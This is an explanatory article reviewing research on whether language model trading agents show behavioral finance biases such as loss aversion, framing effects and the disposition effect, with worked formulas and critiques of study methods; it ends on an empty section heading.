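# Do language model agents reproduce behavioral finance biases when managing money?

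## What are the biases, and what is a language model agent?

Behavioral finance is the study of the systematic mistakes people make with money and how those mistakes affect prices. Psychologists and economists have catalogued many of these biases since the 1970s. People hold on to falling shares, trust their own forecasts too much, buy what everyone else is buying, and turn down good bets because they might lose. An LLM agent is a large language model (a program trained to predict and produce text) that is given a goal, information and the ability to take actions, such as placing orders, over many steps.

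Researchers now study the two subjects together because people let such agents choose and place trades. In September 2026 the US broker Robinhood began offering one to all of its roughly 29 million customers, as Roberts reported in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (2026). Researchers can test these agents for the errors already documented in people. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave language models experiments that psychologists had designed for people.

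### The rational benchmark

A choice is an error only relative to some standard. Bini and colleagues use the usual one in economics, which has one part for preferences and one for beliefs. The part for preferences is expected utility, under which a person weights each outcome's value by its probability and chooses the option with the highest total.

EU = p₁u(w₁) + p₂u(w₂) + …

Here w is the wealth a person ends up with, p is its probability, and u is how much that wealth is worth to her. For most people u rises more slowly as wealth grows, because an extra thousand dollars matters less to the rich than to the poor. Under expected utility, it is therefore not a mistake to be cautious, for example by refusing to bet one's life savings on a coin flip.

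The standard for beliefs is Bayes' rule, which determines how far news should move an opinion. Suppose an investor thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a company is in trouble. Troubled companies publish their accounts late 50 percent of the time, healthy ones 10 percent of the time, and this company is late. Her new estimate should be (0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1), or about 56 percent. She would be ignoring the news if she stayed at 20 percent and overreacting if she jumped to 95 percent.

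Neither part depends on the price she originally paid. A share trading at $70 has the same prospects whether she bought it at $50 or $90. Tax is the exception, because the bill on a sale depends on the purchase price.

Not every departure from this benchmark is a human bias. Bini and colleagues classify each answer from a model as rational, human-like (the answer most people give) or neither. A model that picks the worse bet through bad arithmetic is wrong, but it hasn't reproduced any of the catalogued biases. FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, uses "bias" more loosely in *GenAI* to cover any output skewed by a model's design or by poor data.

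### Six biases

**Loss aversion** means giving losses more weight than equal gains. A well-off investor shows it when she refuses a coin flip that would win her $150 or cost her $100, though she would gain $25 on average.

The standard formula comes from prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed in 1979 as a description of how people actually choose. In their account people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some reference point, often what they have now, and pay much less attention to final wealth. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, wrote the value of a gain or loss x as:

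v(x) = xᵅ for gains (x ≥ 0)

v(x) = −λ(−x)ᵝ for losses (x < 0)

In the simplest form, both exponents equal 1, so a gain of $100 is worth 100 and a loss of $100 is worth −100λ. Here λ is the weight of a loss relative to an equal gain, and λ = 1 means no loss aversion. At λ = 2, a coin flip that could lose $100 is acceptable only if it could win at least $200. Tversky and Kahneman's median estimate of λ, from 25 graduate students, was 2.25, and researchers who test language models often use it as the human benchmark.

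Researchers infer λ from people's choices, and their estimate depends on the exponents they assume. Suppose someone is barely willing to accept a coin flip that wins $200 or loses $100. If both exponents are 1, the simplest case, that person's λ is 2. If both are 0.88, the value Tversky and Kahneman estimated, it is about 1.84. The full theory also replaces probabilities with "decision weights" that inflate small chances, though this matters less for even odds.

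A **framing effect** occurs when someone chooses differently because the same outcomes are described as losses instead of gains. Bini and colleagues illustrate it with a pair of questions from Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 work. In the first, you receive $1,000 and then choose between a sure $500 more and a 50 percent chance of $1,000 more. Most people take the sure $500. In the second, you receive $2,000 and then choose between a sure loss of $500 and a 50 percent chance of losing $1,000. Most people take the gamble. In both questions, the sure option leaves you with $1,500, and the gamble leaves you with $1,000 or $2,000 at even odds, so no utility function u can justify switching. Switching violates a principle that Tversky and Kahneman call description invariance.

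This happens because the exponents are below 1, so the second $500 counts for less than the first. A sure gain therefore looks better than a 50% chance of twice as much, and a sure loss looks worse than a 50% chance of losing twice as much. Loss aversion plays no part, because both options in the second question are losses, so λ multiplies each of them and cancels out. An agent with no loss aversion (a λ of 1) could still show a framing effect.

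The **disposition effect** is the tendency to sell assets that have risen since purchase more readily than assets that have fallen. For example, an investor who needs cash owns two shares, one bought at $50 and the other at $90. Both now trade at $70, and she expects the same return from each. She shows the effect if she sells the one she bought at $50 and keeps the other. *The Disposition to Sell Winners Too Early and Ride Losers Too Long* (Shefrin and Statman, 1985) named the effect and tied it to an aversion to realizing losses, regret, self-control, tax and mental accounting (treating each holding as a separate account). *Are Investors Reluctant to Realize Their Losses?* (Odean, 1998) found the effect among a discount broker's customers in every month except December, when selling for tax reasons peaks.

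The disposition effect is a pattern of trades that several causes can produce. *Large Language Models as Calibrated Measurement Instruments for Behavioral Parameters* (Yee and Koh, 2026) describes this as a general obstacle to measuring biases, since one observed choice can reflect several biases at once.

The next two biases are errors of belief. The economist Nicholas Barberis counts them, along with prospect theory's preferences, as the "big three" that matter most for investors and prices.

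**Overconfidence** is believing one's judgments to be more accurate than they are. An analyst is overconfident if she is 90 percent sure of her price ranges but the price falls within them only half the time. A test needs many forecasts, because one miss doesn't prove overconfidence. Economists often model an overconfident investor as treating information with error variance σ² as though the variance were σ²/κ, with κ above 1. At κ = 4, the investor's ranges are half as wide as they should be. Daniel and Hirshleifer (2016), in *Overconfident Investors, Predictable Returns, and Excessive Trading*, use overconfidence to explain why both individuals and professional managers trade aggressively despite low net returns.

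**Extrapolation** is expecting recent price moves to continue more than the evidence warrants. Yee and Koh write the forecast as the average return plus a fraction θ of the difference between the latest return and that average. If a share gains 1 percent in an average month and has just gained 10 percent, an investor with θ = 0.5 forecasts 5.5 percent for next month. If monthly returns are unrelated to one another, the right forecast is still 1 percent. Where trends do persist, some extrapolation is correct, and only the excess is a bias.

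**Herding** is setting aside one's own information to copy others, as when an investor whose research suggests a share is overpriced buys it because everyone else is buying. It is hard to tell when this is a mistake, because other people's purchases may carry real information, which she should take into account under Bayes' rule. Language model agents can also appear to herd without copying one another. A thousand agents may sell on the same morning because they run on the same model or read the same news. This correlated action could move a market just as herding does, but preventing agents from copying one another would not stop it.

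All six terms, when applied to a model, describe patterns in its output. For example, a λ of 2 is not evidence that the model feels bad when it loses money.

### One trading decision

FINRA defines an AI agent as a program that can interact with an environment, plan, decide and act for a user without predefined rules. Roberts describes Robinhood's version, in which a customer names the agent, picks an OpenAI or Anthropic model to run it and types instructions in plain English. The instructions can be as simple as to buy $200 of Ford stock, or they can set up what the company calls a Loop, which checks the market every morning and trades when certain conditions hold.

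Suppose, for illustration, that the instruction is to review the portfolio each morning and sell a holding whenever something better turns up. In a typical design the decision runs like this:

1. At the set hour, ordinary software starts the model and hands it a prompt: the company's standing instructions, the customer's goal and any limits. The prompt may include a persona prompt, an instruction telling the model what kind of investor to be, such as "rational" or "loss-averse".
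2. The software adds market data. It may supply prices and news automatically, or wait for the model to produce a request for them and then fetch the answer.
3. It adds memory. The model retains nothing from yesterday's session, so the software has to store past trades and notes and paste them back in.
4. The model produces text that works through the options and ends in an order, say to sell ten shares of one company.
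5. The software checks the order against the customer's limits, asks for approval if the customer has chosen that setting, and passes it to the broker. The result goes into tomorrow's memory.

The scaffold is everything here except the model. Some scaffolds also include other agents, such as one to gather research and another to criticize the plan.

The scaffold partly determines which biases are possible. If the stored record lists each share's purchase price and its gain or loss since then, the model has a reference point, and a disposition effect can appear. If the record holds only quantities and current prices, the model can't tell winners from losers unless it can infer them from a price history. Similarly, an agent can't copy other investors if its data feed doesn't show what they are doing. A measured bias is therefore a property of a model in a particular set-up, and may disappear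 if either changes.

Models also give varying answers to the same prompt, so experimenters ask it many times. This affects how to interpret their sample sizes. Yee and Koh ran 100 agents for each persona on each model, so each group of 100 consisted of repeated runs of the same model.

### What training might put in

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word or word fragment across a huge corpus of human writing. In post-training, developers shape its answers and reasoning by showing it examples of good answers. They also have people compare its answers and adjust it toward the ones people prefer, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Many also train it on problems with checkable solutions, such as those in mathematics or programming. This helps produce a reasoning model, which works through a problem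 before answering, whereas a conversational model mainly answers directly. Training is usually over by the time the agent trades, so a bad month changes only what is in its memory.

One reason to expect a language model to be biased is that investors often write down their mistakes. They post that they will sell as soon as a share gets back to what they paid, or that a rally has further to run, and a model that predicts such sentences well must have learned the pattern behind them. RLHF might add to the bias, because the people who compare the model's answers have human attitudes to risk. Bini and colleagues conjecture that it pulls models' preferences toward human ones.

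But the same corpus also contains textbooks that describe these patterns as errors, Kahneman and Tversky's own papers, and decades of columns advising readers to cut their losses. A model trained on it can continue either an exam answer or a forum post. Bini and colleagues suggest that more data and computing power help a model with questions that have a statistically correct answer. Some of the causes Shefrin and Statman proposed, such as regret and weak self-control, may also have no counterpart in a program with no savings to lose. That difference matters less than it seems to, because a model can reproduce the sentences of people who feel regret without feeling any, and an agent's sentences become trading orders.

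Neither argument predicts which kind of text will win out in a given prompt, or by how much. That takes experiments.

### Four kinds of test

In the easiest experiment to run, the **one-off question**, the researcher sends the model a gamble or a matched pair like the one above, records the answer, and repeats. The question often has an exact rational answer, and the researcher can change one word at a time. However, the model has very likely seen the classic questions in training, together with the majority's answer and an explanation of why it is wrong. Whether it gives the majority's answer or the rational one, it might be repeating what it saw, which would tell us little about how it handles an unfamiliar choice.

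In a **portfolio task**, the agent receives holdings and prices and decides what to buy, sell or keep, sometimes over many rounds. Its orders do not affect prices. The disposition effect has to be tested this way because measuring it requires a purchase history. To rule out memorized prices, Yee and Koh invented assets with names like "Asset X427" and generated their price paths by computer. They concede that a model may still recognize the structure of a familiar problem.

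In a **simulated market**, the agents trade with one another and their orders set the price. The experimenter decides what the asset will pay, and so knows its fundamental value, which is what those future payments are worth. The experimenter can therefore see whether individual errors cancel out or build into a bubble.

**Live trading** uses real prices as they arrive, and sometimes real money. The model cannot have memorized these prices, but the researcher gets only one run of history and never learns any asset's true value. Profit is a poor guide to bias, because an agent that chases trends will look skilled in a rising market, and a perfectly rational one can lose money for months. To find a bias, the researcher needs a full record of what the agent held, what information it had and what it ordered.

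## Do language models weigh losses more than gains?

Most language models show little or no loss aversion when researchers offer them coin flips for small stated amounts. Estimates of λ, the weight given to losses relative to gains, mostly fall between 1 and 1.2, while Tversky and Kahneman's figure for people was 2.25. Whether the models differ from people depends on which human estimate one accepts. The coin-flip results may also be a poor guide to how the models would handle a portfolio.

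### How researchers estimate λ

The simplest method is a list of coin flips in which the possible loss keeps growing. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, kept the gain at $6 and raised the loss a dollar at a time from $2. The model either accepts each flip or rejects it and gets nothing. Suppose a model gives these answers:

| Possible gain | Possible loss | Expected value | Answer | Gain ÷ loss |
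|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | $2 | +$2.00 | accept | 3.00 |
| $6 | $3 | +$1.50 | accept | 2.00 |
| $6 | $4 | +$1.00 | accept | 1.50 |
| $6 | $5 | +$0.50 | reject | 1.20 |
| $6 | $6 | $0.00 | reject | 1.00 |
| $6 | $7 | −$0.50 | reject | 0.86 |

This model's limit lies between $4 and $5. At the limit, the gain equals the weighted loss, so 6 = λ × loss. A limit of $4 would make λ 1.5, and a limit of $5 would make it 1.2. Yechiam and Tarabeih take the average, 1.35. Ordinary caution about wealth can't easily explain the refusal at $5, because under expected utility a bet this small should worry only someone to whom a few dollars matter a great deal.

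The method is coarse near 1, where most models score. A model with no loss aversion accepts the $5 loss, but at $6 accepting and rejecting are equally good. If it rejects the $6 loss, the formula gives (6/6 + 6/5)/2 = 1.10. If it accepts the $6 loss and rejects the next one, the formula gives 0.93. Yechiam and Tarabeih got an average of 1.09 from GPT-4o with no other material in the prompt, and they interpret this as losses counting about 10 percent more than gains. But a model that computed expected values and declined fair bets would score about the same.

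A grid of gambles gives more information. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, combined ten gains with ten losses, each running from $5 to $14, and fitted this equation to the answers:

P(accept) = σ(β₀ + β_G × G + β_L × L)

G is the gain, L is the loss, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The coefficient β_G measures how much an extra dollar of gain raises acceptance, β_L measures the effect of an extra dollar of loss, and λ = −β_L/β_G. If β_G is 0.5 and β_L is −1, it takes two extra dollars of gain to make up for one extra dollar of loss, so λ is 2. The constant β₀ captures any reluctance to gamble that doesn't depend on the amounts, which the $6 list can't separate from loss aversion.

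Only gambles that can either win or lose are informative about λ. *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (2026) compared four OpenAI models and found that GPT-4.1 gambled more than GPT-4o, and GPT-4o more than GPT-4, when every possible outcome was a loss or zero. λ cancels out of such choices, as it did in the framing example, so this result doesn't show that loss aversion declined.

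### How loss-averse are people?

Yechiam and Tarabeih list three estimates newer than Tversky and Kahneman's, each pooling many experiments, and the three disagree. Brown, Imai, Vieider and Camerer (2024) found a mean λ of 1.96 across 150 studies. Walasek, Mullett and Stewart (2024) found 1.31 across 17. Yechiam and Zeif (2025) reanalyzed Brown and colleagues' data, keeping only lotteries with gains and losses of equal size and in no particular order, and found 1.07, not statistically distinguishable from 1. Yechiam is a party to this dispute, as co-author of the lowest estimate.

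The design of the gambles can matter this much because people may judge an offer against the other offers they see. Suppose an experimenter offers gains of up to $20 and losses of up to $10. Someone who accepts the better half of the offers will accept when the gain is more than about twice the loss, and will appear to have a λ of 2. If gains and losses both go up to $10, the same person will appear to have a λ of 1.

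Whether the models "reproduce" the human bias depends largely on which estimate of human loss aversion is correct. A model with a λ of 1.1 is much less loss-averse than people if the human figure is 2.25 or 1.96, but about as loss-averse as people if it is 1.07, in which case people have little bias to reproduce. Studies of language models usually present only the high figures.

### What the models chose

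*LLM economicus?* (2024), by Ross, Kim and Lo, was an early attempt to map language models' biases using utility theory. Later researchers have applied similar methods to newer models.

In February 2026, Yee and Koh offered four models coin flips that would either lose $100 or win an amount that varied. Their six persona prompts described a rational investor, a loss-averse one, an overconfident one, one who values the wisdom of crowds, one who judges companies by their resemblance to past successes, and one who believes trends persist. Under the rational prompt, the loss-aversion coefficient λ was 1.12 for GPT-4o-mini, 1.18 for GPT-4o, 1.46 for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 1.90 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

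Yee and Koh conclude that "baseline" models have a bias toward rationality. The evidence doesn't support this, because their baseline is the rational prompt, which describes an analytical investor who decides by expected values and Bayesian updating. The models were therefore following an instruction when they put little extra weight on losses. Testing the models' own tendency would require a prompt with no persona, and all six prompts include one. Surprisingly, Gemini's λ was 1.90, close to what Brown and colleagues found in people, despite the instruction to use expected values.

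Two details of the comparison also make the conclusion look stronger than it is. The 1.12 in Yee and Koh's summary of results is GPT-4o-mini's estimate, the lowest of the four, which average about 1.4. The 3.00 they report for the loss-averse persona also comes from GPT-4o-mini. And they tested their conclusion against human values of λ from 2.0 to 2.5, a range that excludes the estimates from all three meta-analyses above. Their appendix also gives the sample behind 2.25 as 300 people, when it was 25.

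*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (Marks and Vollberg, 2026) comes closer to a neutral test. In June 2026, Marks and Vollberg told nine models only that they were participants in a study of decision-making and should pick the option they preferred. Each model went through 90 gambles 30 times, with stakes from £0.20 to £12. In 30 of the 90 gambles, a possible gain was set against a possible loss. They estimated λ from those 30 gambles, along with separate exponents for gains and losses.

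| Model | λ | Fit (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.59 | −0.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.19 | 0.46 |
| Grok 4.3 | 1.08 | 0.66 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.08 | 0.73 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.05 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.04 | 0.71 |
| GPT-5 nano | 1.03 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.03 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.88 | 0.21 |

The last column shows how well prospect theory describes all 90 choices. Zero means it does no better than assuming the model gambles at the same rate whatever the offer, and a negative number means it does worse. The two models with the worst fit, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 4 Maverick, produce the ends of the 0.88 to 1.59 range. The other seven lie between 1.03 and 1.19. GPT-4o-mini gambled 54 percent of the time even when the gamble had the lower expected value, and Llama 4 Maverick rarely gambled whether or not the odds favored gambling.

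The design probably didn't produce these low values of λ. The possible gain ranged from half the loss to three times the loss, so a model that accepted the better half of the offers would have had a λ of about 1.75. Five of the nine models instead took the gamble at least 94 percent of the time when its expected value was higher than the sure option's, and at most 10 percent when it was lower. When the expected values were equal, most models usually took the sure option.

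Marks and Vollberg also asked the models to rate how each outcome would feel, on a scale from −50 to +50. When the models rated one outcome at a time, eight of the nine gave gains stronger ratings than equal losses, the opposite of loss aversion. Gemini 3 Flash rated large gains at the top of the scale and large losses only about halfway to the bottom. This asymmetry largely disappeared when the models chose between gambles. Asking an agent how it would feel about a loss is therefore a poor way to find out what it will do, since the models' ratings did not reliably predict their choices better than the amounts of money did.

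Tak and colleagues tested smaller models whose weights anyone can download. The most useful comparison is within Alibaba's Qwen3 family, which can run with or without reasoning before the answer. With reasoning on, Qwen3 had a λ of about 1. Several models that answered directly gave no usable estimate.

### Estimates that mean nothing

In those cases the fitted β_L was sometimes positive, which would mean that the models were more likely to accept a gamble when they could lose more. This is not a plausible preference, and Tak and colleagues conclude that these models had failed to represent the task.

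Such an estimate is unstable because it is a ratio of two fitted coefficients, and both can be close to zero. Suppose a model answers almost at random, so that neither amount affects its choices. Both true coefficients are then zero, and the fitted ones differ from zero only by chance. One run might give β_G = 0.02 and β_L = 0.01, for a λ of −0.5. The next might give 0.01 and −0.04, for a λ of 4. Neither λ describes a preference, and averaging many such values or comparing them with a human benchmark doesn't change that.

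Results are also hard to interpret when a model never varies its answer. When Tak and colleagues prompted Qwen3 to act afraid, it rejected every gamble, including a coin flip that would win $14 or lose $5. That might reflect a very high λ or a refusal to gamble on any terms, and the data can't distinguish the two.

λ is also hard to estimate when choices are perfectly rational. Marks and Vollberg reworded the gambles as a decision to buy a stock just before news that was equally likely to raise or lower its price by stated percentages. GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5 followed expected value almost every time and declined the fair bets. Any λ slightly above 1 would produce the same choices. The software still returned an estimate of 1.106 for several test conditions, but Marks and Vollberg put it in parentheses and tell readers not to cite it. In the one condition with enough variation to interpret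 the estimate, λ was 1.007.

Even a sound estimate depends on how the researcher asks. Kimi K2.5's λ was 1.07 when each gamble arrived in its own prompt and 1.28 when all of them arrived together, in a simpler version of the fit. Yee and Koh also found that their estimates became much noisier at a temperature of 1.0. (Temperature is a setting that controls how much randomness goes into a model's answers.)

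### Caution without losses

The strongest test of models released later in 2026 measures risk aversion rather than loss aversion. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, a November study from the research group Rethink Priorities, offered models a choice between a sure gain and a coin flip between two outcomes, neither of which was a loss. They estimated the certainty equivalent, the sure amount that a model treats as equal to the gamble. An agent is risk-averse if that amount is below the gamble's expected value. Because the task involves no losses, its results can't be used to estimate λ.

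Models can also be cautious for reasons other than loss aversion. The researchers raised a gamble's expected value from $10 to $10 million, with a payoff of either half or one and a half times that value. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral at $10 but gave up about 8 percent of the expected value to avoid the risk at $10 million. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash went from about 5 percent to 15 percent, and Claude Sonnet 5 went from 10 percent to 24 percent. At the top stake, Sonnet 5 would accept about $7.6 million for certain instead of an even chance of $5 million or $15 million. Many people would make the same choice, and it is consistent with expected utility theory.

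This growing caution at higher stakes is different from loss aversion. In the simplest version of prospect theory, λ has the same effect at every stake, so a person who turns down a $150 gain against a $100 loss also turns down a $150,000 gain against a $100,000 loss. An agent that accepts the small bet and refuses the large one may just be risk-averse. Researchers need to test more than one stake to distinguish the two.

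Risk aversion seems more common among models than loss aversion. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that every model in its sample required a higher expected return to accept more risk, though Qwen 3 (14B) required a much smaller increase than Gemma 2 (9B). A quadratic utility function, which gives no special weight to losses, described the models' choices reasonably well.

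Some models are more cautious with other people's stakes, which matters for an agent that trades for a customer. Mikaelson and colleagues used a gamble worth 10 tokens on average, for which a neutral model scores about 9.5. Opus 5 valued it at 9.1 when choosing for itself and 8.0 when choosing for a person. Kimi K3 went from 9.6 to 7.8. GPT-5.6 Sol stayed at 9.5.

### Do gambles predict what happens with a portfolio?

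The best evidence that language models weigh losses more than gains is a correlation of +0.42 that Yee and Koh found between λ from the gambles and the disposition effect in a separate portfolio task. They take this as a sign that one underlying trait drives both.

The correlation shows that the prompts and models that raise one measure tend to raise the other, but not that a λ measured in advance would predict how an agent with ordinary instructions trades. Yee and Koh pooled all four models and all six personas, and an instruction to find losses painful could easily change the answers in both tasks. A model retains nothing between calls, so a run of the gamble task and a run of the portfolio task share only the model and the prompt, unlike two tests of the same person. Under the rational prompt alone, Claude 3.5 Haiku had the second-highest λ of the four models and the lowest disposition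 effect, at zero.

Marks and Vollberg's stock task doesn't settle the matter either. Its wording is closer to trading, but it is still a coin flip in which the model knows the odds and the size of both moves and owns nothing beforehand.

Ownership seems to make a difference for Qwen3-4B, which showed almost no bias in the coin flips. People usually demand more to give up a mug than they would pay to get one. The standard explanation for this pattern, called the endowment effect, is that giving up the mug feels like a loss. Tak and colleagues asked the model for its prices on mugs, notebooks and similar goods. On average it would sell for as little as $5.17 and pay as much as $7.89. This is the reverse of the human pattern, but it isn't rational, because an agent that acted on those prices could buy an item at $7.89, sell it at $5.17 and lose $2.72 each time. The researchers suspected that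 the model took selling to mean getting rid of something unwanted, so they reworded the question to say that the item was a gift and someone else had asked to buy it. The selling price still stayed below the buying price.

Mikaelson and colleagues think newer models look steady and neutral in gambles because they compute each option's expected value and choose the highest. In line with this, older OpenAI models were closer to neutral when they were shown all the options together or worked through the problem before answering, both of which make the calculation easier. The researchers suggest this is a reason why a model's answers about lotteries may not predict what it does as an agent.

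If they are right, the low values of λ come from a calculation that an agent can rarely make when managing a portfolio, because nobody tells it that a share has a 50 percent chance of rising 8 percent and a 50 percent chance of falling 5 percent. The agent has to estimate the odds from news and past prices, often with the purchase price in its records. A model that handles stated odds perfectly may still let the purchase price affect its decision.

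## Does the wording of a choice change what they choose?

Wording often changes what models choose. When researchers describe the same money as "preserved" in one prompt and "lost" in another, models that answer directly switch between the safe option and the gamble, sometimes more than people do. Models that reason before answering are less affected by wording when a calculation shows that one option is better. Investment decisions rarely come with such a calculation, and without one, the evidence on reasoning models is much less reassuring.

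### The same money, described twice

Kahneman and Tversky's pair of questions is a clean test of wording because it states every amount. In one, people first receive $1,000, then choose between a sure gain of $500 and a 50% chance of gaining $1,000. In the other, they first receive $2,000, then choose between a sure loss of $500 and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. The possible final amounts are the same in both.

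In the original experiment, 84 percent of the group choosing between gains took the sure option, compared with 31 percent of the group choosing between losses, a gap of 53 points.

Prospect theory reproduces the switch with the exponent of 0.88 that Tversky and Kahneman later estimated. Ignoring decision weights, a sure $500 is worth 500^0.88, or about 237, and a 50% chance of $1,000 is worth half of 1,000^0.88, or about 218, so the theory predicts a preference for the sure gain. For losses, the values are −237λ and −218λ, where λ is the loss-aversion coefficient, so it predicts a preference for the gamble.

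The wording matters only if people ignore the money they have just received. *Prospect theory* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1979) calls this the isolation effect, a tendency to disregard whatever all the options have in common. Anyone who added the $1,000 or $2,000 back in would see that the two choices are the same. A language model could easily do this addition because the prompt contains all the amounts, but it may not.

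### "Preserved" and "lost"

For *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) collected 11,519 choices from six models in November 2026. The choices covered four scenarios: a disease outbreak, a storm, a wildfire and a reserve fund. They wrote each scenario in both a gain and a loss version, so that a difference between topics couldn't be mistaken for an effect of wording.

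In the reserve fund scenario, an organization has $600,000 at risk. The safe option preserves $200,000 for certain. The gamble has an unknown chance, "plausibly between 10% and 50%", of preserving everything, and otherwise preserves nothing. A second version describes the same options as losses. The safe option loses $400,000 for certain, and the gamble has the same unknown chance of losing nothing. At a 30% chance, the middle of the range, the gamble preserves $180,000 on average, so a careful manager could defend either option. It is hard to defend switching between them when the wording changes from "preserved" to "lost".

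The table shows the share of safe choices across all four scenarios when the models had nothing else to read, followed by the gap when they could first open "cards" with more information. The gap is how many percentage points more often a model made the safe choice when the prompt was worded in terms of gains rather than losses. The researchers calculated it before rounding, so Qwen3's is 69 rather than 70.

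| Model | Safe, gain wording | Safe, loss wording | Gap, no cards | Gap, 2 cards | Gap, 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% | 5% | 79 | 44 | 32 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% | 28% | 69 | 2 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 38% | 62 | 11 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 23% | 60 | 36 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 59% | 41 | 15 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 70% | 27 | 17 | 7 |

Without cards, all six models shifted in the same direction as people. Four shifted by more than the 53 points in the original experiment, though the questions differed, so the comparison is loose. Chandramouli and Gernand also gave the scenarios to 198 students, whose gap was 19 points when they had opened at most one card. But the students saw each topic in only one wording, and always saw the gain scenarios first, so the effect of wording can't be separated from the effects of topic and fatigue.

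The two versions may differ slightly in meaning as well as wording. "$200,000 is preserved" leaves the other $400,000 unmentioned, and a reader could take it to mean at least $200,000. Chandramouli and Gernand raise a similar doubt about their outbreak scenario, which is worded as 200 people being saved in one version and 400 dying in the other. The psychologist David Mandel has found that the human effect in the classic disease problem largely disappears after accounting for how people interpret such numbers. The $1,000 and $2,000 questions don't have this problem.

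### Does more information help?

Each scenario came with seven cards covering topics such as cost, timing and the worst case. The model saw the titles, selected up to two, three or four cards to read, and then made its choice. Gaps were smaller with cards in 17 of 18 comparisons, but were reliably within 10 points in only two. For Qwen3 and GPT-4o-mini, the gap grew again as the limit rose from two cards to four.

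The reserve fund results with cards are more encouraging than the averages. Under gain wording, every model protected the $200,000 in at least 89 of 90 runs. Under loss wording, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Qwen3 and Gemini still almost always took the safe option. Llama took it in 78 of 90 runs, and GPT-4o-mini in only 19. For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, most of the remaining gap between the two wordings came from the outbreak scenario that mentioned deaths.

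The cards favored the safe option, so the results don't show that reading them cured the bias. In the reserve fund scenario, the cards said that the gamble could breach a loan covenant, would take until the next fiscal year to resolve, and was "likely" to lose the full $600,000. A model that leaned toward gambling on losses therefore read mostly reasons not to. It might have become more cautious without becoming less sensitive to wording. The prompt also changed from one step to two when cards were available, which could account for part of the first drop.

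All six models answered with a single letter and no working, and Chandramouli and Gernand switched off Gemini's reasoning to keep the comparison even. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and none is from Anthropic. The results are a reason for caution about cheap, fast models, but they don't show what happens when a model works through the problem first.

### Models that reason first

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (February 2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, compared reasoning and conversational models. They tested 20 models, six of them intermediate training versions of others in the set, and 360 people in the United States. The models and people chose between the same three pairs of gambles, in a gain version and a loss version. In one pair, the gain version offered a sure $3,500 or an 80 percent chance of winning $5,000, and the loss version replaced winning with losing. The researchers also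 swapped the order of the options and varied whether the model had to explain itself.

The models split into two groups. The choices of GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with those of an agent that always picks the option with the higher expected value, and the order of the options hardly affected them. For conversational models such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the correlation was below 0.5, and the order had a large effect. An agent built on a conversational model might buy a different share if the software listed the shares in another order. Comparisons between variants of the same open models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning explains the difference between the groups.

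Ge and colleagues also report that reasoning models were nearly indifferent to gain and loss framing, conversational models were not, and people were closer to the reasoning models. The last part is surprising, since framing is a famous human bias. It probably comes from how they measure consistency:

consistency = 1 − average of |p(gain) − (1 − p(loss))|

Here p is how often someone picks a particular option, say the gamble. A perfect score requires picking the gamble as often in one version as rejecting it in the other. Four imaginary choosers facing the $3,500 pair show what this rewards:

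| Chooser | Gambles on gains | Gambles on losses | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows expected value | always | never | 1 |
| Plays safe on gains, gambles on losses | never | always | 1 |
| Flips a coin | half the time | half the time | 1 |
| Always avoids risk | never | never | 0 |

The second chooser gets a perfect score despite showing the full classic human pattern, and the fourth gets zero even though steady caution is rational. The two versions also leave the chooser with different amounts of money, so switching choices between them need not violate description invariance. The score therefore can't show that people are less prone to framing effects than conversational models. In the researchers' fitted model, people's choices among losses are close to random, which would push their score up.

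The finding about reasoning models is more reliable because it doesn't depend on this score. A model that follows expected value for both gains and losses should show little framing effect, at least when the options differ in expected value, as they do in the $3,500 pair, where the gamble has an expected value of $4,000. In Kahneman and Tversky's pair, both options have the same expected value, so a model could do the arithmetic correctly and still have only the wording to base its choice on.

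### Advice without a right answer

When a customer asks whether to make an investment, there is often no expected value to compute. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 240 such requests, a quarter of them about finance and the rest about health, careers and legal rights. One version of each request gave the chance of success ("60% chance of a favorable outcome"), and the other gave the chance of failure ("40% chance of not achieving" it). The models had to answer yes, no or uncertain.

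The answer changed in 32.4 percent of cases. Outright reversals between yes and no were rare, at 0.6 percent. In the most common change, a model was uncertain when it read the chance of success and said no when it read the chance of failure. This can lead a customer to drop an investment they would otherwise have considered.

Reasoning models also changed their answers when the wording changed. GPT-5 did so in 33.4 percent of cases and Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the steady models in Ge and colleagues' study, in 32.6 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer in 22.8 percent and GPT-4o-mini in 63.3 percent. Gemini's rate was lower, 14.1 percent, in a smaller test with more conversational wording. The most likely reason these results differ from Ge and colleagues' is that most of these requests don't contain enough information to determine a correct answer, so good arithmetic doesn't help.

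In a follow-up with three models, Zhang and colleagues reduced the effect of wording by putting both probabilities in every prompt, so that the model read about the 60 percent and the 40 percent together. The share of choices that changed with the wording fell from 34.2 to 6.7 percent, about the rate at which a model changes its answer when asked the identical question again. Telling the model to look past the wording lowered the share only to 22.8 percent.

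### Stated odds and track records

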